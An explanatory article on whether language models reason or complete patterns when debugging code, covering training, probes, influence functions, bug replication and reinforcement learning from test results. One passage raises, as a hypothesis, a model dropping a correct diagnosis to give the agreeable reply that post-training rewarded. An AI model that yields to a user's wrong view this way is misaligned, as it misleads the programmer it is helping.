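# How a next-word predictor can appear to reason through debugging problems

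## From a bug report to a reply, one token at a time

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers in the program until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing and source code. These models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which programmers use for debugging, or finding out why a program does the wrong thing and fixing it.

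Debugging seems to require reasoning, because someone has to work out what the code does, compare that with what it should do, and trace the difference to a line of code. It isn't obvious how a text predictor could do any of this, yet assistants often produce correct diagnoses, sometimes contradicting the user's own explanation of the fault. Researchers still disagree about whether assistants are only completing patterns from their training text or reasoning in a fairly ordinary sense of the word.

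### The bug

Here is a small Python function that should return the average of the last n numbers in a list:

```python
def average_of_last(values, n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(values) - n, len(values) - 1):
        total += values[i]
    return total / n
```

A user calls the function with the list [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2, expects 7.0 and gets 3.0. The user blames integer division, which discards the fraction. The model replies that "/" already keeps the fraction in Python 3, and that the bug is instead in the loop, which stops one element early because `range` excludes its end.

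The reply is right. Python counts positions from zero, so the four numbers are at positions 0 to 3. The loop's bounds are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3, and `range(2, 3)` contains only the number 2. Position 2 holds the 6, so the total is 6 and the function returns 6 / 2 = 3.0. If the second bound becomes `len(values)`, the loop also visits position 3, the total is 6 + 8 = 14, and the function returns 7.0.

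The user's theory about integer division fails in any version of Python. The correct total, 14, divides evenly by 2, so integer division would still have returned 7. The output also has a decimal point, and integer division of 6 by 2 gives a plain 3. The theory is understandable, though, because in Python 2, "/" between two whole numbers did drop the fraction. *PEP 238* (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001), a design document for the language, proposed the change that made "/" return a fractional type from Python 3.0 on, even for 2/1.

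### The loop that writes the reply

Before the model receives the bug report, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them complete words. The byte-pair encoding algorithm picks them by frequency, so a common word like "loop" usually gets its own token, while a name like `average_of_last` breaks into several.

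Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, and the network reworks these lists layer by layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the network as computing an internal state for every position in the text, in each of several dozen layers. Through attention, the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. For each position, the network computes a query (roughly, what information is relevant to this token), a key (what kind of information the token has) and a value (the information itself). The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, the scores become weights that add up to one, and the first position receives the weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Every layer adds its results to the existing state instead of overwriting it. By the upper layers, the state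 at the end of the user's message can hold information from the loop line, the list and the complaint about division.

The prediction comes from that last position. The network's output there is one score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The operator chooses the temperature τ. Suppose that after "the loop stops one element" the token "early" is twice as probable as "short" when τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 the odds become 4 to 1, and at τ = 2 they shrink to about 1.4 to 1. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The University of Toronto's course notes *How Large Language Models Work* show the prompt yielding word 1, the prompt and word 1 yielding word 2, and so on. Generation ends when the model outputs a special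 token that marks the end of the reply.

So the reply's own words become part of the model's input. Once "the division is fine" is in the text, every later token is conditioned on that statement as well as on the user's report. Chance also affects the reply. *Debugging with a large language model*, a textbook chapter from the University of Michigan School of Information, shows four replies from an early, weak Llama model to the same bug report. They gave four different diagnoses in the same assured tone, and only one was exactly right. GPT-6 Astra also produces its text token by token. With the right tools, it can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

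### Two stages of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as guessing, checking and updating. The model reads "Mary had a little" and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Training software then checks which token follows in the text and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With p = 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1, and with p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The software then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the penalty. Training can use so much text because the correct next token is already in it, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, including source code and technical documentation.

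Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In CSET's example, a base model could continue "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" with working code, but would probably not give a useful answer to a polite request for the same function. A bug report could have the same problem. On a forum, one complaint about a broken loop often follows another, so a second complaint would be a good prediction.

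Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example dialogues, then to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. Reasoning models go through a further step. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to make its models produce a long chain of thought before they answer. For code, the reward can depend on whether a program passes its tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also places post-training after pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines a phase between the two, shorter than pretraining, that often mixes in extra code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions.

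"Next-word predictor" therefore accurately describes how an assistant writes but only partly explains how it came to write that way. Post-training shifts the model's probabilities towards the kinds of replies that received approval or passed a check, so they no longer estimate how a web page would continue.

Laubrock's results suggest that a base model can already contain the knowledge a task needs, but that post-training changes more than tone and format. It also affects how well the model's answers use that knowledge. Laubrock compared six openly available base models with their post-trained versions on German texts written by people and by AI. Probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal states, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and post-training made them worse on average. Post-training helped with true and false negated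 statements. Several base models answered poorly there, although probes could read the truth from their states almost perfectly, and post-training repaired the answers. Neither task involves code. If the same holds for bugs, a network can contain the information that a loop stops early and fail to use it in the reply, and post-training can make that failure more or less likely.

### What would count as reasoning

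The reply about `average_of_last` reads as if someone had thought through the problem. It applies a general rule about `range` to a specific loop, traces the index to where it stops, which the user had not mentioned, and contradicts the user's diagnosis.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes reasoning in the everyday sense as reaching a sound conclusion by linking steps that follow from each other. Testing for reasoning requires a stricter definition, because a text can display such steps even if its conclusion doesn't depend on them. Here, **reasoning** means reaching a conclusion through intermediate results that the conclusion depends on and that carry over to unfamiliar cases. **Pattern completion** means producing what usually follows in similar text, without working out the case at hand. In the example, the intermediate results are `range(2, 3)`,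 the single element 6 and the total 6. If the diagnosis depends on them, it should disappear when someone corrects the bound, and it should stay the same when the list is one that nobody has ever posted.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions. It separates memorization, which reproduces a text almost exactly and works only when the wording changes little, from learned association, which still works when the text is paraphrased. (Both count as pattern completion here.) It reserves "reasoning" for a search in which the next step and the decision to stop both depend on the results of earlier steps. The paper warns that a correct answer does not show which of these produced it. A model that has seen three school mathematics questions of some type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as routine.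 Off-by-one errors in Python loops are surely closer to the second case.

One reply can mix completion of familiar text with computation. Both rules the model needed are stock text. Python's *bpo-40620*, a record of a documentation change, shows the official tutorial's wording that the end point is never part of the sequence. Stanford's *Python range() Function* abbreviates the rule as UBNI, "up to but not including". A sentence about "/" in Python 3 could also come from completion alone. Where this loop stops depends on its bounds, so that part looks more like a computed result, although "one element early" is also the sort of phrase that follows a question about `range`. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the model computed the stopping point or completed a familiar phrase.

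Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. They argue that a model learns to reason step by step when each next token depends on only a little of the preceding text. For example, a written line such as "i is 2, total is 6" can contain everything needed for the next line. When the next token depends on a long stretch of text at once, they argue, the model's behaviour is closer to pattern recognition.

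Current models still complete familiar patterns where they should work out the specific case. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on plain questions phrased as riddles. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the plain questions, mostly because they looked for a clever answer when the question didn't need one. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to a literal reading on the large majority of the plain questions. A model could make the same mistake with a bug report that resembles a familiar one.

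Some researchers would drop the word "reasoning". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a model as a fixed rule that maps contexts to next-token probabilities. On this view, its reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities and carries no guarantee of logical consistency. Models do lack that guarantee, but the same description would fit a rule that diagnosed every bug correctly, so it doesn't settle what computing the rule involves. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) questions the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching, arguing that people also rely on pattern matching for everyday causal problems because it suits the problems they meet.

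### Five explanations and what they predict

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a model reasons as a human would, and that a much-cited critique from Apple depended on a quirk of now-obsolete models. According to the Toronto notes, a predictor could learn the structure behind its data, much as astronomers worked out the laws of motion from dots of light, or it could get stuck on a decent but wrong theory.

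Nwadike and colleagues say the model works through a problem in the steps it writes out, since one pass through a fixed number of layers cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute point to the ordinary software around the model, which can run the code during debugging. Mitchell adds that people anthropomorphize almost anything that produces language.

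| What produces the reply | If someone rewrites the program but keeps its behaviour | If the bug is new | If the user insists on the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of similar exchanges | Accuracy falls as the text moves away from familiar forms | The reply names the nearest familiar bug | The reply follows whatever usually comes next in such exchanges |
| An internal model of what code does | The diagnosis stays the same | The model finds it, if the program is short enough to track | The internal states still register the fault, even if the reply gives in |
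| Computation carried by written steps | The diagnosis holds with steps and weakens without them | Success depends on the steps, and altering one changes the answer | Tracing the loop again supports the first answer |
| Help from running the code | The diagnosis holds while the model can run tests | The model finds it if some test exposes it | The reply can point to an actual output |
| Interpretation by the reader | The reply seems equally thoughtful, right or wrong | A fluent wrong diagnosis passes for reasoning | Firmness looks like conviction, and giving in looks like reconsidering |

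More than one row can apply at once, and some cells are hard to tell apart in practice. A diagnosis that survives a rewrite is evidence against plain recall, but an experimenter has to take away the model's tools before crediting it with an internal model of the code. The last column needs the most care because a model that drops a correct diagnosis under pressure may have recalled it, or may have worked it out and then produced the agreeable reply that post-training rewarded.

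## What predicting text about code can teach

Recall of similar exchanges and an internal model of what code does would both have to come from training, mostly from pretraining, which supplies most of the code a model is trained on. Whether pretraining favours one or the other depends partly on how it scores predictions and partly on what the training text contains.

### The penalty for a wrong prediction

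Averaged over the whole training text, the penalty −log p becomes the loss. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes it with θ for the model's parameters:

L(θ) = average of −log p_θ(next token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the text contains the faulty `average_of_last`, a call with [2, 4, 6, 8] and n = 2, and the words "it prints". The next token is "3", the start of 3.0. One model has not followed the loop and spreads its probability over common results of such functions. It puts 0.6 on "7", the average of the last two numbers, 0.15 on "5", the average of the whole list, and only 0.05 on "3". Its penalty is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. A second model has traced the loop and puts 0.95 on "3", so its penalty is about 0.05.

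Most published code works, though, and guessing does fairly well on working code. With the loop corrected, the next token is "7", and the guessing model has a loss of −log 0.6, or about 0.5. If nine in ten such programs are correct, its average loss is about 0.76 per program, compared with 0.05 for the model that traces.

Tracing therefore improves prediction only at the few tokens that depend on it. If one token in 10,000 is of this kind, tracing lowers the loss over the whole text by about 0.00007. Even at that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 10 trillion training tokens would include a billion examples to learn from.

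The formula doesn't strictly require any tracing. Izzo points out that if a model could represent every possible function of its input, the lowest loss would belong to a table of counts:

p(next | context) = count(context followed by next) / count(context)

Such a table is pure memorization, and it has no entry for a program that never appeared in the training text. Izzo compared the table with the predictions of Pythia, a family of fairly small open models whose training text is public. On a sample balanced by the length and frequency of the passages, the predictions matched the table almost perfectly in 20% of cases and differed in the rest, sometimes completely. Agreement on this text, which the models had seen in training, generally rose with model size and with more training. The comparison does not show what the models do with new text, and most text is new in this sense, because a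 passage of twenty or more tokens seldom occurs twice.

### Threads, commits, reviews and logs

Programmers write a lot of text in which the next token depends on what some code does. On a question-and-answer forum, the asker posts the code, the wrong output and often a theory about the cause. An answer might say, "The division is fine, but `range` leaves out its end." The most likely words after "the bug is in" depend on the code earlier on the page.

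Version-control software, which stores a project's history, records each change as a commit. A commit contains the old lines, the new lines and a short message, perhaps "fix off-by-one error". Predicting the message takes the name of the concept, and predicting the new line takes the repair itself. In code review, a colleague comments on a change before it enters the project, and a question like "doesn't this skip the last element?" ties a suspicion to one line. Error logs add what the computer did. A loop that runs too far along a list can produce `IndexError: list index out of range` and a line number. (`average_of_last` raises no error, so it would leave no such trace.)

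A model trained on forum threads can also learn the tone of a correction more easily than its content. People often post a bug because their own explanation has led nowhere, so even a model that ignores the code can reasonably predict an answer that opens by rejecting that explanation. Naming the faulty line is much harder. A confident "that isn't the problem" is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the bug.

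### A robot with five commands

Web text is too large and messy to show whether prediction alone can teach what code does. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, built a case small enough to check. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid, with only five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text showed the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program, but left out the grids in between.

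Jin and Rinard then trained a 350-million-parameter network from scratch on these texts, with next-token prediction as the only objective. To test it, they gave it new pairs of starting and final grids and had it write a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs worked.

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the last quarter of training. For the first half, the programs were repetitive and only about 10% worked. At one point the network answered every request with nine commands to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter it learned to write varied programs, but accuracy reached only 25%.

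About every 4,000 training steps, Jin and Rinard trained probes to read three facts from the network's activations as it wrote programs: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A single score combining the three accuracies was lowest while the network was learning to write varied programs, then rose along with the share of programs that worked. It ended at 63.2% for the simplest probe and 82.3% for the most powerful one, although no training text had shown the robot's position partway through a program.

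However, the activations might hold only a list of the commands so far, and a probe trained on robot positions could learn to execute the list itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right turns. In a harsher version they changed the meaning of all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to read the new robot states from the old activations. The new probes did worse than the old ones. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well, since one set of meanings should be about as easy to learn as another.

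| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probe's own learning can't easily explain the drop, but the drop isn't always large. The most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped. A small loss is expected there because, without obstacles, the new path is a mirror image of the old one. But the same probe still reached 76.1% with all five commands reassigned, so a good part of its original score may come from its own learning. The experiment supports some internal tracking of the robot but doesn't establish a complete simulation.

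Recall is a less likely explanation because of how Jin and Rinard chose the programs. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training texts never showed the grid as it stood after only one to five commands. Yet the most powerful probe read the robot's state after each of those early commands about as well as after the sixth. The network's programs also became shorter on average than those in its training text even as more of them worked, which would be unexpected if the network were imitating the training programs.

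One counterexample from a toy language is enough to refute the claim that predicting text can never produce a representation of what a program does. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a large model trained on the web. These Karel programs had no loops or conditionals, so the bug in `average_of_last` could not arise in them. Every training program was correct and came with five demonstrations of its effect, which code on the web seldom has.

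Full-size coding models provide some related evidence. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) let 26 models read a programming task, then blocked their access to its description before they wrote any code. The strongest models could still write many correct programs, using activations at a short stretch of neutral text after the description. The researchers then computed how these activations differ between two tasks, using only prompts in other programming languages. Adding that difference to the activations usually made the model write the second function instead of the first, still in the language of the original prompt. The models' representation of what a program should compute is therefore partly separate from how a given language expresses it. This means the models have more than a store of familiar code, but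 the study covers writing programs from descriptions, and finding a fault in someone else's program may be different.

### Procedures or stored answers

Jin and Rinard controlled everything their network read. Nobody can do that for a commercial model, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents had mattered. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their pretraining text. For each document they wanted to know how much it had raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. Retraining the model without the document would settle that, at an impossible cost. An influence function approximates the result:

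influence of document d ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L(d, θ) is the loss on the document. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. H describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for how easily the parameters move in each direction. A document scores high if lowering the loss on it also makes the answer more probable.

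Ruis and colleagues asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were school mathematics, such as two-step sums or the slope of a line through two points. If the models were retrieving stored answers, documents containing those answers should rank among the most influential. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Yet when they searched part of the document sample, they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had not ranked high.

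Text about how to do the calculation ranked high instead. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. With the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included some that gave the method as a formula or as code. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as expected from its share of the text. It was similarly over-represented among the documents that made answers less probable, so its influence was strong but not always helpful.

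The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, which would reverse their conclusion. They think this is unlikely for something as common as arithmetic on small numbers, and that seems right. It is less clear that the result extends to debugging, because they tested only simple mathematics that the models could do at least 80% of the time.

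Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), including Ruis, later tested directly in *Programming by Backprop* whether a model can learn a procedure from its description. They trained models on the source code of invented functions without showing any outputs, then asked for the outputs. Training on the code alone achieved little. But when Qwen3-14B was first trained on 100 other functions with both code and worked examples, it scored 37% on functions it had seen only as code.

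Learning to predict a function's text evidently doesn't teach a model to run the function. A model trained on enough code together with its results can sometimes predict the results of new code, and developers can strengthen this ability by training it on records of programs as they run. The models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt, as it normally is in debugging.

It is less clear that code itself is what helps. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) disputes the common finding that code in the training text improves reasoning in general, and credits structured reasoning signals instead. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a warm-up on abstract procedural data, before any ordinary text, improves what a model later learns from language, code and mathematics. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding reasoning-style text to pretraining brought gains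 of up to 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. All three results fit the idea that models benefit from text that sets out a procedure, whatever the notation. Such text would include a forum answer that explains a loop step by step, but might not include source code without any explanation.

### Known bugs, word for word

Project histories contain bugs as well as repairs, and the same loss function applies to both. If the same opening lines precede a buggy line in three copies of a file and the repaired line in a fourth, a model minimizes its loss by giving the buggy line a probability of 0.75.

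Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, using 546 known bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and compared the first line of its continuation with both the historical bug and the later fix. GPT-4o wrote the exact fix 151 times and the exact bug 152 times. Another 32 of its lines were closer to the bug than to the fix but did not match it exactly, so 83% of its buggy lines were verbatim copies. Gemma-7B had the lowest share of the seven main models, at 15%. Guo and colleagues report an average of 44.44%, but pooling their counts gives about 40%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested separately, had a share of 37%.

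An exact match doesn't prove that the model remembered the line. In one case GPT-3.5 used the variable `p1` where the code needed `p2`, just as the original programmer had, but anyone could make that mistake independently. A second test makes memory more plausible for GPT-4o. On bugs from late 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in its training text, the share of its buggy lines that exactly matched the original bug fell from 83% to about 21%. Gemma-7B showed no such drop.

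The models only had to continue the code, and nothing in the prompt indicated that a bug was near. Reproducing the historical line is a good prediction in that case, so the results show what prediction rewards, not whether the models could find the bug if a user asked. The models are also old now, and repeating known bugs could not explain how GPT-6 Astra finds unrecorded security flaws.

Copying has not gone away, though, even in a model that can reconstruct a program without access to the text. When Christensen and colleagues showed the 2026 model Gemma-4-31B an example program and asked for the same algorithm in the same language, it reproduced the example exactly in 39 of 40 trials. When they hid the example after the model had read it, the model never reproduced it exactly but wrote a correct program 31 times.

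### Does predicting an expert take expertise?

People often argue that a model can't predict what an expert will write next unless it has the expert's knowledge. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. In his account, which he admits is simplified, children learn to add partly because they need addition to correctly predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

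That example is too easy, because a child or a model can remember "six". Sums of two three-digit numbers are a better example, because there are 810,000 of them and a method for adding takes far less room than a table of results. Christensen and colleagues argue similarly about code. If K programming languages can all express the same function, a network that represents the function once avoids storing K − 1 extra copies. Limited room therefore favours general methods when there are many cases and the text includes their results.

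The usual reply is that shortcuts lower the loss too. The guessing model in the `average_of_last` example did tolerably well because most code works. We also can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it. Christensen and colleagues trained two small networks on an artificial language and got both to nearly the lowest possible loss. The first could attend only to the last eight tokens, and the second to the whole text. They then tried to insert a function and a language into the activations as separate parts, which worked in 99% of trials with the first network and 9% with the second. As they point out, the second may hold reusable parts elsewhere, but the two networks clearly didn't develop the same organisation in the same place despite their equal loss.

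*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that memorization and generalization emerge at roughly the same time, early in pretraining, so training doesn't seem to proceed neatly from memorizing to understanding.

The argument has another weakness for debugging. Experts' answers often depend on work they don't write down. Someone who answers a forum question may have run the code first, but a model that sees only the question and the answer has to predict the answer some other way, or hedge. Many people on forums are also wrong, and a model that predicts forums well must predict their answers too. So the argument holds as a claim about perfect prediction, which for the outputs of unfamiliar programs would require something equivalent to tracing them. Actual training stops well short of that, and the model learns to imitate people who lack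 expertise along with whatever expertise it acquires.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender stands by this description of what large language models do when people use them to synthesize text.

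Bender's reasoning behind the phrase, given in lecture slides, is that models trained only on the form of language have no access to meaning, whereas people in conversation build up a shared model of the world. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, an earlier paper by Bender and Koller had concluded from this argument that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". That conclusion was wrong, since even the smaller model in the study by Ruis and colleagues could usually do two-step sums.

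Code is an unusual case for this objection because one meaning of a program is what it does when it runs, and text can record that. According to Jin and Rinard, Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests. The Karel network was not equipped to do this. The objection has more force for what the code is meant to do. The function's name and the user's complaint indicate that the user wanted the last n numbers, but nothing in the faulty loop does. Probes for a robot's position can't settle whether a model understands that purpose or only associates the words with typical code.

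Alexander argues that the parrot view confuses the process that shaped the network, prediction, with what the network computes. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving an equation isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to a theory popular in neuroscience, brains learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input, and nobody concludes that people are just predictors. His Astral Codex Ten post illustrates the distinction with research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares that number with the expected line length by a kind of rotation. It predicts the next token through this computation, not by looking up which words tend to come before a line break.

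The answer rebuts the claim that a model "just" predicts the next word. It doesn't show that a given reply involved reasoning, since training on prediction can also produce a network that memorizes lines of Java and repeats them, bugs included. Alexander goes further, holding that the structures prediction creates look like "good, normal thinking" in people and AI alike. Neither an analogy with brains nor the training loss can establish that for a debugging reply. The claim that a model produces text "haphazardly" is also about what happens inside the network, and Jin and Rinard found evidence against it in the one small setting they studied.

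## What running the program adds, in training and in use

Pretraining text seldom records what a program did when it ran, and a model gets a low loss for accurately predicting someone's bug. Running programs can help with both problems. During post-training, developers run the model's code and reward the model when the code works. They also add records of program runs to the training text. Many assistants can also run code while answering.

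### Rewarding code that passes

Researchers call the first method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Suppose the training task is to repair `average_of_last`. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because chance affects each token. Training software then runs tests on each attempt, such as checking whether the list [2, 4, 6, 8] with n = 2 now gives 7.0. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

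The next step compares the attempts with each other. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula from Group Relative Policy Optimization, the most widely used version of the method:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r + ε)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an A of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The software then adjusts the network to make the tokens of passing attempts more probable and those of failing attempts less probable, in proportion to A.

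Every token in an attempt receives the same A, whether or not it helped fix the bug. An attempt could contain a false diagnosis of integer division, a needless change to the "/", and a correct repair to the loop, and still pass. Training would then reinforce the false diagnosis along with the repair. If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

RLVR also changes what the word "predictor" means, because there is no document to predict. The model writes the text itself, and a token becomes more probable if it belongs to an attempt that worked. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce a buggy line as often as people wrote it, whereas a test that catches the bug pushes the line's probability towards zero. (Preference training has a similar effect, with approval in place of a test.)

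### New abilities, or old ones more often

A model must sometimes succeed before RLVR can reward it. Some researchers conclude that the method only makes existing abilities more reliable. They test this by giving the base model many tries at each problem. If p is the chance of success on one try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the base model can solve a problem at all, a large enough k should reveal it.

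Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran this comparison on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and a version they had trained with RLVR. On a single try, the base model solved 10.3% of the problems and the trained model solved 19.8%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 and interpreted it as the trained model finding solutions more efficiently that the base model could already reach.

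To find where the gain arises, Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write solutions, but replaced its top choice of token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. These substitutions, about 4% of tokens, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% alone. Most of the substitutions in successful solutions were ordinary wording changes. So RLVR directly changed few token choices, but each change altered the text from which the base model continued, and the solutions became nearly twice as long.

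In a smaller study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 saved stages of RLVR on school arithmetic. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its success within 256 tries from 94.5% to 96.9%. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained probes to detect the mistakes from its activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored about 0.80 to 0.84 for the main type of mistake, with no trend over training. The model seems to have become better at giving correct answers without representing errors any more clearly. But the first saved stage came after 200 training steps, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. First-try accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain.

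The test with many tries also has a weakness, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once. The base model gave 9.4 different answers in 16 tries on average, so some of the successes that came only after many tries may be luck. A program that has to pass a good set of tests is much harder to get right by accident.

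The dispute also depends on what "already there" means. By this measure, a repair that the base model writes once in 10,000 tries counts as an existing ability, even though a user would almost never see it. Whichever side is right, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% turns a useless assistant into a good one for someone with a broken program.

Other results suggest that RLVR can extend a model's abilities. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a project called ProRL reported that abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike the training data, but plateaued on others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some far more often than others, and then applied reinforcement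 learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits sharpened what the network already did well but narrowed the range of cases it could get right. Using the rare digits widened that range at first, but then the network began to forget the common ones.

Nguyen and colleagues argue from this and from experiments on language models that training on hard problems expands the range of problems a model can solve. Forgetting can hide this gain in subjects the base model already knows well, but there is less to forget in unfamiliar ones. That would explain why studies of school mathematics and of unfamiliar puzzles reach opposite conclusions.

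Evidence on code is thinner. *LUMOS* (2026) compared OLMo 2 models before and after their RLVR stage on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.8% to 45.3% with one try but fell from 59.0% to 54.4% with eight. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with eight tries after RLVR, so the pattern isn't consistent even within one model family.

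For debugging, it matters even more whether a rewarded method carries over to new cases. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained a model on equations between strings of characters. The model learned to derive answers for familiar types of equation, but on unfamiliar types it went back to listing candidates, which didn't work. Adding a related kind of equation to the training data did much to restore the derivations. By this report's definition of reasoning, the model trained without those equations had learned a procedure but only partly learned to reason with it.

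These experiments show that a higher score after RLVR doesn't have to mean a new ability. But none of them used a model near the size of the current commercial ones, so we can't tell from them how much the method can achieve when a leading company applies it at full scale.

### Predicting what each line does

RLVR checks only the outcome. Developers can also train a model on what happens along the way. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, point out that a model can learn to write `for i in range(n):` without learning which values `i` takes or when the loop stops. An execution trace supplies that information. It lists each line as the computer executes it, followed by the values of the variables. For the faulty function and the list [2, 4, 6, 8], a simplified trace looks like this:

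| Line executed | Result |
|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `total` is 0 |
| `for i in range(...)` | `i` is 2 |
| `total += values[i]` | `total` is 6 |
| `for i in range(...)` | the loop ends |
| `return total / n` | the function returns 3.0 |

The objective is still next-token prediction, but guessing now increases the model's loss much more, because most of the right-hand column depends on following the program. The trace also makes the bug easy to spot, because it shows the loop running once when it should run twice. But the model still needs to know what the function is for to recognize that once is wrong.

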